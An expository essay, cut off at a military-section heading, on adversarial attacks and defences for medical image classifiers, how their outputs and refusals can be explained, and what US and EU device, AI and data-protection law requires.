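# Explaining adversarially defended classifiers in medicine and the military

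## What an adversarial defence decides and what it leaves unexplained

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have built classifiers for photographs of skin lesions, images of the retina and scans of tumours. Armed forces want them for automatic target recognition, software that assigns the military objects in a sensor image to classes such as tank or truck. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure fits their settings, called weights, to labelled examples, so nobody writes the rules down. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) observed that a person usually cannot understand the reasons for a network's predictions, even when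 the network performs well.

A small, deliberate change to an input can make such a network get it wrong, even though a person looking at the changed image may not notice any difference. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, made one at Bern University Hospital. They trained a network to outline the liver on CT scans, using a data set from 131 patients with liver tumours, and it did well on scans not used in training. When they added a faint pattern of noise to one of those scans, the outline became visibly wrong.

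An adversarial defence makes a classifier resist input changes designed to fool it, or detects the changed inputs and rejects them. Most defences do not explain the resulting decisions. A patient whose scan the software rejects, or a commander who receives the label "tank" from a defended classifier, may want to know how that outcome came about and whether it was right. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

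### How large a change, and made by whom

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, it is an image x + δ, where δ is an added pattern such that f(x + δ) differs from y while the distance between x and x + δ stays within a limit ε. The survey mostly measures that distance by the largest change to any single pixel, written ‖δ‖∞. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the attacker can change every pixel's brightness by up to 0.01.

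Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. To find a damaging δ, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the spoiled liver scan, does this in one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit.

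The limit ε is part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and may change. Mercolli and colleagues say a threat model should cover the attacker's goals (any wrong answer, or one in particular), knowledge (the full network, or only its outputs) and capabilities (the size and type of change). Without one, they argue, nobody can say anything about a model's robustness, because they would have to assume that the attacker can do anything. Whether the classifier for phishing websites in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) counts as robust depends on the chosen ε. Projected gradient descent succeeded against it in 5.75% of cases at an ε of 0.01, in 14.70% at 0.1 and in 52.15% at 0.3.

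Medical vendors seldom publish their networks, so an attacker will rarely have full access to one. This secrecy protects less than one might hope, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. Whoever evaluates the defence also chooses ε, the limit on the size of the pixel changes. A defence built for small pixel changes guarantees nothing against someone who places an extra object in the scene, because that attack is outside the threat model.

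### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training has received more attention than any other defence. It solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and E(x, y) for the average over training examples and their labels. For each example, training first searches for the change no larger than ε that increases the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to make the average loss on these worst cases as small as possible, and repeats both steps. Mercolli and colleagues write the same formula with a general set Δ of permitted changes in place of the limit ε, and warn that a suitable Δ can be hard to define.

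Dong and colleagues describe adversarial training as generally preserving performance on clean inputs, but Mercolli and colleagues cite work in which it lowered accuracy, and add that it needs more computation. It matters more to the person receiving the result that the output looks the same with or without the defence, since the network still returns a label and perhaps a score. A patient cannot tell from these whether anyone tampered with the scan, whether an undefended network would have answered differently, or which part of the image influenced the result.

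The formula rewards agreement with y throughout the neighbourhood of x. It contains no term for the features the network relies on, and none that checks whether y is correct. If an annotator mislabelled a scan, the procedure pushes the network to assign the wrong label to every image within ε of that scan.

### Refusing the input

A detector runs before or alongside the classifier and flags inputs that have probably been tampered with. Dong and colleagues formulate it as a second, binary classifier trained to output 0 for genuine inputs and 1 for adversarial ones. It does not recover the right diagnosis from a tampered image.

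Many detectors read the activations of a network's hidden layers, which are the numerical outputs that each intermediate stage passes to the next. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues use them to attach an authenticity score to each prediction. One version finds the training examples whose activations at a chosen layer are nearest to those of the new input. A later version follows the input through all the layers and records its distance at each from a set of reference points; adversarial inputs tend to drift away from these. The nearest-neighbour version filtered out most of the spurious predictions when the attacker did not know that the detector existed. The group left the harder test, an attacker who does know, for later work. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attackers may get round any single published defence.

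Suppose such a detector rejects a scan because its distance is 14.2 and the threshold is 12. The patient learns only that the scan is unlike the training data, in a space whose axes have no names. Tampering could produce that distance, but so, plausibly, could an unfamiliar scanner or a rare anatomy, and the distance alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. An acceptance means only that the input looked normal, and a normal scan can still get the wrong label. Carrara and colleagues regard their score as a step towards explanation because it relates a decision to observed training data. A system could go further and display the nearest training images, which would give a radiologist something to look at but would not explain why the network treats those images as alike.

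*FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 numbers, including edge density, from the image itself rather than from hidden layers, and passes them to a small conventional classifier that outputs "adversarial" or not. An engineer can name these quantities, so the method's claim to be more interpretable has some merit. But "this scan has an unusual edge density" only describes the scan's statistics and doesn't answer the patient's question of whether someone altered it.

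A defended system abstains when it refuses to give a class, whatever the reason. Some systems abstain because certainty is low, even when there is no sign of an attack. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) describes the usual method, in which a function r(x) measures certainty and the system withholds a class whenever r(x) falls below a threshold. From outside, this may look identical to an abstention triggered by a suspected attack, although low certainty calls for a second reader and a suspected attack calls for a security officer.

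Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, wrote that nobody had yet considered how to explain a classifier's refusals, and *Even if* (2022) found surprisingly little work on the problem. Later papers, such as Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give explanations with formal guarantees, but for linear models, which are far simpler than the networks that read scans. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (2020) built the reason into the refusal. A second model reads attributes from the image, and the system accepts the classifier's answer if the attributes support the same class. If the attributes don't meet the conditions for any class, the system refuses and can give that as the reason. The models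 in that study rejected between 10.15% and 15.05% of decisions. The method guards against uncertain predictions and is not an adversarial defence, so it is an open question how the attribute model would perform if someone attacked it too.

### Cleaning, randomising and voting

The remaining defences change the classifier's input and leave the classifier itself unchanged. A cleaning step, often called purification, is a function ψ meant to turn a tampered image back into a harmless one without altering clean images. The classifier then labels ψ(x) instead of the original image x. Dong and colleagues see a particular danger in medicine that a filter may remove a lesion along with an attacker's noise, because the pixels that distinguish one diagnosis from another often occupy a very small area.

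Cleaning also means that the clinician looks at x, the image from the scanner, while the software labels ψ(x), the cleaned image. If the two differ near the suspicious spot, the label is based on different evidence from what the clinician sees, and nothing in the label indicates this. An abstention after cleaning is even harder to interpret, because the doubt may come from the scan or from the cleaning.

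Other methods add random noise to the input, or hide random parts of it, and take a vote over many such copies. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method of this kind, yields a certificate if the majority is large enough. The certificate is a statistical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the winning class. The vote is harder to explain than a single prediction. One noisy copy may get its label from the edge of a lesion and another from the background, so 900 votes out of 1,000 for "malignant" may depend on different parts of the image. If no class wins clearly enough, the method abstains. The patient might see how the votes split, but would not learn why the copies received different labels.

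*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) comes closest to explaining a vote. It scores each feature's importance for an ensemble, a classifier that combines many predictions. If an attacker flips the label by changing at most T features, the method guarantees a lower bound on how many of the changed features appear among the e features it ranks as most important. This helps an investigator find the tampering, but it does not show whether the original label was correct.

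### What an attribution can tell

*EnsembleSHAP* belongs to a large group of methods that work by attribution. An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel or feature a score for how much it influenced the output, and software usually draws it as a coloured overlay on the image. SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) are the best-known numerical version. They split a single output f(x) into a base value, which is the model's expected output across the data set, plus one contribution per feature:

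f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give the example of a loan application. The risk score starts from a base value of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The final score is 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes knowing which attributes a system used from knowing how it used them. A saliency map shows only which attributes were used, whereas a decision tree also shows how. The paper also asks for an explanation of how the model came to be that way, which neither a saliency map nor a SHAP value provides. If an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a map may show that the shell mattered. The people in charge will also want to know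 what in the training data caused the mistake, since that may suggest where else the system will make it.

This literature often refers to three properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert would point to. Stability is how little it changes when the input changes slightly.

In practice, an explanation can have one of these properties without the others. A map that highlights the tumour is plausible even if the network relied on a mark in the corner of the film, and a faithful map of that network would look absurd. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, that only one matches the process that produced it, and that users may be unable to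 tell which kind they have been given. They accept a merely plausible explanation when the aim is to make a service robot less puzzling, but want the true one for accident investigation and legal compliance.

An attacker can also target the explanation. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* distinguishes changes that alter the prediction from changes that alter the explanation but not the label. A defence that protects only the label does not help against the second kind of attack, so the system would still give the right answer but with a manipulated explanation.

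### Explanation and justification

Here, an explanation is an account of how a decision arose, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the decision was right to make or rely on. The distinction entered discussions of machine learning partly through Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) credits them with the idea that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it.

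Explaining a prediction used to justify it as well. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, note that users of the rule-based expert systems of the late twentieth century could read the chain of rules and judge for themselves whether it held. They argue that explaining how a learned model reached a prediction no longer automatically justifies it, because even a domain expert cannot evaluate the steps. Lawyers draw a similar distinction. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and a justification adds why the decision is right and just, typically by citing a rule broader than the case at hand, which a SHAP value of 0.3 for recent defaults does not provide.

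*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, warns that justification can turn into persuasion. Tajouri and colleagues define justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable to the person who receives it, and a convincing but false explanation might meet that definition. Where a wrong label can injure someone, it seems safer to use the stricter sense of justification, which is grounds for thinking the decision is right.

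Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the epistemic part of such grounds, the reliability of the output, rests on the model's overall track record rather than on any single decision. Developers and the institutions that use the model have to establish that record, and the person affected can expect only an assurance that someone competent has done so. Contesting an individual decision is a separate matter, and the person affected bears the burden of finding the error. Huang and Grote acknowledge an opposing view, on which a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Their own account comes with a condition. A test result is a good guide to reliability in use only if the test set is large enough and the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test data. This matters a great deal for defended classifiers,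 because attackers deliberately supply inputs that do not follow that distribution.

### A worked example with two features

For example, suppose a toy classifier judges moles by the irregularity of the border, x₁, and the evenness of the colour, x₂, each scaled from 0 to 1. It calculates the score 2·x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and labels a mole "malignant" if the score is positive. A mole at (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it "malignant".

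Following Biran and McKeown, the effect of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its value, so the border contributes 1.2 and the colour −0.4. This account is completely faithful because it is the computation itself. SHAP gives another faithful account by comparing the mole with an average one. If the average mole sits at (0.5, 0.5), the base value is 0, the border contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the colour contributes −1 × −0.1 = 0.1. The total is again 0.3, but the colour now counts in favour of "malignant" instead of against it. Both accounts are correct answers to different questions, and a patient who sees one without its baseline could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

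Robustness is also simple to calculate. An attacker who can change each measurement by at most ε lowers the score most by decreasing x₁ by ε and increasing x₂ by ε, which cuts the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The score reaches zero when 3ε = 0.3, so the label stays the same if each feature changes by less than 0.1. If the attacker changes each by 0.11, the mole's measurements become (0.49, 0.51), the score drops to −0.03, and the label flips.

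The other defences introduce more numbers. If the system abstains whenever the score lies within 0.35 of zero, it will refuse to classify this mole, and the patient learns only that the score of 0.3 is below the threshold. If it adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each measurement and takes a vote among the noisy copies, about 91% of them come out "malignant". That 91% reflects how far the mole lies from the boundary relative to the noise, not the probability of cancer, though it would be easy to misread it that way.

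Reversing every sign gives the classifier −2·x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which scores the same mole −0.3 and labels it "benign". Its contributions, −1.2 and 0.4, are equally faithful, and its label also holds for any change of less than 0.1 per feature. The two classifiers are equally robust and equally well explained, but at most one is right about this mole, and the score, contributions and margin don't show which. A dermatologist might prefer the original classifier because irregular borders are a known warning sign. That is a good reason, but it comes from dermatology and doesn't depend on the margin.

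A track record would give a different reason to rely on the label. Suppose biopsies had confirmed 85 of every 100 moles that the original classifier labelled "malignant". This record supports the new label only if the new mole resembles the old ones, and tampering puts that resemblance in doubt. The margin reduces the doubt. If an attacker changed each measurement by less than 0.1, the untouched mole would have received the same label, so the tampering did not produce the label and the record from untampered inputs still has some bearing on the case. But the record does not show whether this mole is one of the 15 in 100 whose label a biopsy would not confirm.

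## What medical device and data protection rules ask of a defended classifier

A man has a chest X-ray before a hip operation. His hospital runs software that marks possible lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. The manufacturer trained the network adversarially and added a detector that first checks each image for tampering. The detector flags this X-ray as probably tampered with, so the software abstains and shows the radiologist only "image not analysed". She reads the X-ray without help and reports it as clear. Eight months later, a CT scan shows a tumour where the X-ray had a faint spot.

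In this invented case, the radiologist needed to know at the time whether she could rely on the image. The hospital needs to know whether somebody is attacking its systems, and the regulator needs to know whether the device works as the manufacturer claimed. The patient wants to know why the software rejected his X-ray and whether it would otherwise have found the tumour. Under American and European law, the regulator can get a detailed answer, but the patient can get hardly any answer. Nearly every legal duty concerns the testing, documentation, logging and monitoring of the device in general. There are few rights to an explanation of an individual decision, and most of them don't apply to X-ray software.

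### The American exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The exemption, in section 360j(o) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, has four criteria. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a measuring system. It must work with medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

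The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The X-ray software fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, even if it gives a complete and accurate reason for every mark. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consulting firm's transcript of the document, includes the FDA's examples of software that remains a device, such as a program that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, plays down the idea of a fundamental deregulatory shift, which seems right for image software.

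So software must allow independent review to be exempt from regulation, but a regulated device does not have to allow it. A radiologist whose software the FDA has cleared cannot assume that she will be able to check the basis of its marks.

The guidance is still the FDA's most detailed account of what a reviewable basis would contain. The agency recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Most of this is about the program's track record, but the FDA also recommends patient-specific information, and one of its examples shows that a track record is not enough by itself. In that example, a program uses the written findings in a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarised its performance, but it fails the fourth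 criterion because the clinician cannot see exactly which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

The recommended information also includes any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". On a natural reading, this would include a warning that an image looks tampered with. The message "Image not analysed" would not be enough, because it doesn't tell the radiologist that anything is wrong with the image.

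Under the guidance, the FDA counts summary information about the output of legally marketed detection software as "medical information", which exempt programs may use. A second program could therefore take the nodule marks from the X-ray software, match them to a clinical guideline and recommend a CT scan, and it might not count as a medical device. The radiologist could check how the recommendation follows from the marks, but not why the first program made them. If somebody had tampered with the image and got past the defence, the second program would process the false mark as an ordinary finding.

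As the National Law Review noted, the FDA mostly stopped treating urgent decisions as an automatic failure of the third criterion in its 2026 text, but it now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth. It does so because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which grows when a clinician has no time to consider anything else.

### What the FDA receives and what reaches the hospital

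Because the exemption does not apply, the manufacturer must satisfy the FDA before selling the software. The regulation on medical image analysers (reproduced by FindLaw) covers programs that mark lung nodules on X-rays and specifies that they are not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm, including its main components and limitations, and show by testing that the software improves readers' performance. The labelling must summarise the tests and warn of situations where the device may fail. The FDA would therefore learn about the detector, and the radiologist should learn that the software sometimes refuses images, but neither is entitled to a reason for a particular mark or refusal.

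In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning devices, which go a little further but are not binding. They define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They also include patients among the people who should receive information. For a deep network, the words "when available" exclude most of what the patient in this case would want to know.

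Cybersecurity law is firmer. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide updates, and list the device's software components. The statute doesn't mention adversarial examples, but a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists "model evasion" among the threats a manufacturer should consider. In its general cybersecurity guidance, the FDA recommends telling users how a device responds to a security event and where it stores the logs. A hospital should therefore be able to find a record of the detector's flag if the manufacturer treats it as a security event, but the hospital's security staff may never hear of a flag treated as an image-quality problem.

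If the hospital learns that the refusal may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report this to the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report a death to the FDA. These reports trigger an investigation of the device, but the patient has no right to the results.

Defences also become less effective as attackers adapt. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could help, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies future updates in advance and the FDA reviews them once. Such a plan could in principle cover retraining a detector on new attacks, but the hospital would need to know that the detector would refuse different images from one year to the next.

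### European duties to test, log and monitor

In the European Union, the software must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it. The manufacturer must manage risks, protect the product against unauthorised access, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The regulation contains no right to an explanation of an individual output.

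The AI Act adds further requirements, but exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Under the Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is itself a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The four articles most relevant to a defended classifier place duties on the provider (here the manufacturer) for the benefit of the deployer (here the hospital).

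| Article | What the manufacturer must provide | What this means for the flagged X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Probably a record that the detector flagged the image |
| 13 | Instructions covering accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and known limits and, where applicable, features that help to explain an output | Test results for the defence; an explanation of the flag only if the product has such a feature |
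| 14 | A design that lets a person understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it | A radiologist who knows what an abstention means and can disregard it |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The defence itself |

Article 15 names adversarial examples and requires the manufacturer, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. Either adversarial training, which is a preventive measure, or a detector could therefore help a manufacturer comply. The article sets no ε and no threat model, so the definition of "resilient" is left to the manufacturer, the notified body and eventually the technical standards.

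Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. People disagree about how much explanation this requires, but it seems more natural to read it as not requiring a reason with every output. The more specific duty, to describe features that help explain an output, applies only "where applicable", which suggests that a product without such features can still comply. A radiologist can also interpret "possible nodule" without being given a reason if she knows how often such marks are right. An abstention would be much harder for her to interpret because it could have several causes.

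Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs for at least six months, but the CT scan came after eight. A hospital that kept them only that long could have deleted the record of the flag before anyone had a reason to look for it.

None of these duties applies to the X-ray software yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to medical devices and other regulated products in Annex I from 2 August 2028, a year later than under the original Act. The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 12 to 15 or Article 86.

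According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body had asked for a single route to compliance through device law, but only industrial AI got an exemption. Device makers instead got a new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed acts by 2 August 2027, so it could relax Article 15 for X-ray software before that article applies to it. It would need to explain how the Medical Device Regulation, which covers IT security in general terms and never mentions adversarial examples, protects patients equally well.

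Manufacturers can keep selling a system that was already on the market by August 2028 without making it comply, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in many public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. Manufacturers therefore have a reason not to add a detector to an old product after the 2028 deadline, since doing so might count as a significant change and make the full set of duties apply.

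The rules may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amending the device regulations to make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). This proposal is separate from the Omnibus.

### Whether Article 86 reaches the patient

Article 86 comes closest to what the patient wants. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A missed tumour would presumably meet both conditions.

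But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The X-ray software is high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device, so Article 86 does not apply and the man has no right under the AI Act to an explanation of the refusal, however serious the result.

Some devices are on both lists. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and the Omnibus has a rule on conformity assessment for products that fall under both annexes. If a hospital also used the same network for emergency triage, a patient who waited too long could probably invoke Article 86. It is odd that two patients assessed by the same network could have different rights because one came in as an emergency and the other for a hip operation.

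Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Even where it applies, the patient gets an account of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A hospital might satisfy it by writing that the software refused the image and a radiologist then read it unaided. That account would be true and useful, but it would not explain why the detector reacted.

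### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers medical images regardless of which annex the software falls under. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a controller (here the hospital) makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

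Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a credit agency that calculated scores for banks argued that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A hospital therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign the report. If radiologists approved nearly every output without looking at the images, a patient could argue that the software had made the decision. That argument fails in the present case because the radiologist read the X-ray herself and the software gave no finding for her to draw on. A patient would have a better case if X-rays refused by the detector went automatically to the back of a queue and the delay caused harm.

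In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court ruled on what explanation a person is owed when Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not suffice, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Telling her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough.

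Counterfactual explanations, which describe how different data would have changed the result, suit credit scores better than X-rays. A person can understand and check the statement "With a higher income you would have got the contract." For an image classifier, the smallest change that alters the output may be an adversarial example, which would count as a counterfactual but give the patient no information about his lungs. A useful explanation would have to use only medically meaningful changes, such as removing a spot from the lung, and somebody would have to show that the network responds to the spot and not to a side effect of the editing.

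A manufacturer may also object that disclosing details of the detector would help attackers. Under the same judgment, a controller that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The manufacturer could reasonably ask the authority or court to treat the detector's threshold the same way.

The patient also has a simpler right that does not depend on Article 22. In *FT v DW* (October 2023) the Court held that a patient can get a first copy of his medical records free of charge, even if he wants it for a lawsuit. The man can therefore obtain the X-ray and the report, and probably the flag if the hospital still has it. These show what happened, and an expert might work out an explanation from them. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, and all of these judgments concern the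 original wording.

### Who is liable for the missed tumour

In an American malpractice claim, the patient would have to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that doctors are legally safest when they follow standard care, even if that means rejecting AI advice that turns out to be correct. This encourages them to use AI systems only to confirm what they already think. Here the radiologist had no advice to accept or reject. Whether a competent radiologist would have repeated the X-ray depends on the message she saw. "Image not analysed" sounds like a technical fault, whereas "This image may have been altered" would have given her a reason to repeat the X-ray and made it harder to justify not doing so. A more informative message can therefore shift some of the liability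 from the manufacturer to the clinician.

The patient could also sue the manufacturer. Manufacturers usually bring nodule-marking software to the American market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this kind of clearance does not generally bar state-law claims over a device's design. The patient would need to prove that the detector was defective, and a single false alarm would hardly be enough, since every detector produces some.

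The new EU Product Liability Directive will soon strengthen the position of claimants. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Courts consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when judging whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the patient because a hacker exploited the defect. An injured patient with a lawyer may learn more from court-ordered disclosure than from any of the rights to an explanation.

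Portincasa and colleagues also refer to an AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. National negligence law still governs the claim against the hospital.

### Whether medicine needs explanations at all

Lawmakers have mostly asked for evidence that medical software works, and *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) gives reasons to think this is the right priority. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for a trial. London recommends that developers validate a system for a specific task and that hospitals use it only for that task. He warns that a general preference for explainable systems could leave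 patients with less accurate ones.

The comparison with aspirin is incomplete when somebody may be tampering with the inputs. A drug trial supports the pill in a patient's hand only if it is the same pill that was tested. Manufacturers seal the bottle to guard against tampering, and a detector does a similar job for an X-ray. But a detector's flag is less obvious than a broken seal and has a wider range of innocent causes.

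Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, criticize the explanations themselves. They discuss a heatmap for a network that had diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The heatmap showed where the network had responded, but not which feature in that area it had used. It might have used a cloudy patch of lung, the border of the heart, or a texture from the imaging process. People tend to assume that the network used whatever they would have used, which can make a bad decision look sound. Ghassemi et al. accept that such methods help developers to audit a model, but for individual patients they would rely on thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals.

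Researchers at the FDA have produced some supporting evidence. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose judging explanations by their consistency (stability), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness to the clinician. They tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. When they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the network's accuracy remained stable. The method that removes parts of the network one at a time located the lesions much more accurately than the one that summarises the network's internal activity. The researchers knew exactly where each lesion was because the images were synthetic, but the results may not carry over to real patients. The framework is also only a research proposal, which manufacturers don't have to follow.

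Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, draw a different lesson from the weakness of heatmaps. They warn of an "explainability trap", in which an explanation added afterwards creates an illusion of understanding, and would put more weight on openness about how a model was developed and on models people can understand directly. They also write that the FDA increasingly demands explainable systems for approval, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the rules on image software.

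Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the most developed account of trust without explanation in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They argue that opening the black box may only postpone the problem, because we then need a reason to trust the explanation. In their view, a person is justified in believing an output if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that even when an output is reliable, a physician still has to judge whether acting on it is right for the patient.

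For a defended classifier, this account also needs evidence of how the software performs under attack, because Huang and Grote's condition implies that a record from ordinary X-rays is weak evidence of performance on images altered to defeat the software. Manufacturers could supply error rates under stated attacks, including attacks by people who know about the defence. Article 15 might eventually lead to such tests. They would strengthen the case for relying on the software but would not explain any individual output, a limitation Durán and Jongsma would accept.

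Others think that reliability cannot make up for what patients and clinicians lose when a system's outputs go unexplained. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that a doctor who cannot understand why a system reached its verdict cannot share the reasons with the patient, so the two cannot properly deliberate together. Amann and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that leaving explainability out of decision-support systems threatens core ethical values in medicine. Portincasa and colleagues argue, more practically, that human oversight works only if clinicians can make sense of how a system arrives at its output. If they are right, a radiologist could have the power to override the software, as Article 14 envisages, but no good way to decide when to use it.

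The strength of these objections seems to depend on the decision. A patient with a marked nodule has to choose whether to have a CT scan or a biopsy. For that choice, knowing how often such marks turn out to be cancer is probably more useful than knowing which pixels led to this one, and the doctor can discuss the nodule itself because both of them can see it. A treatment recommendation is different because the system may not weight the risks as the patient would.

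Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, argue that clinicians need an "institutional explanation", an account of why they should rely on the system in the setting where they use it. When the classifier refuses to label an X-ray, such an account suits the radiologist's needs better than a heatmap or a general accuracy figure. Knowing why the classifier abstained is more useful to her than knowing why it chose most labels, because an attack, an unfamiliar scanner and an unusual chest call for different responses. The hospital could tell her how often the detector flags images from that scanner, how many of the flagged images turned out to have been altered, and whom to call, though no rule described here clearly requires it to.

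## What military rules and the law of war ask of a defended classifier

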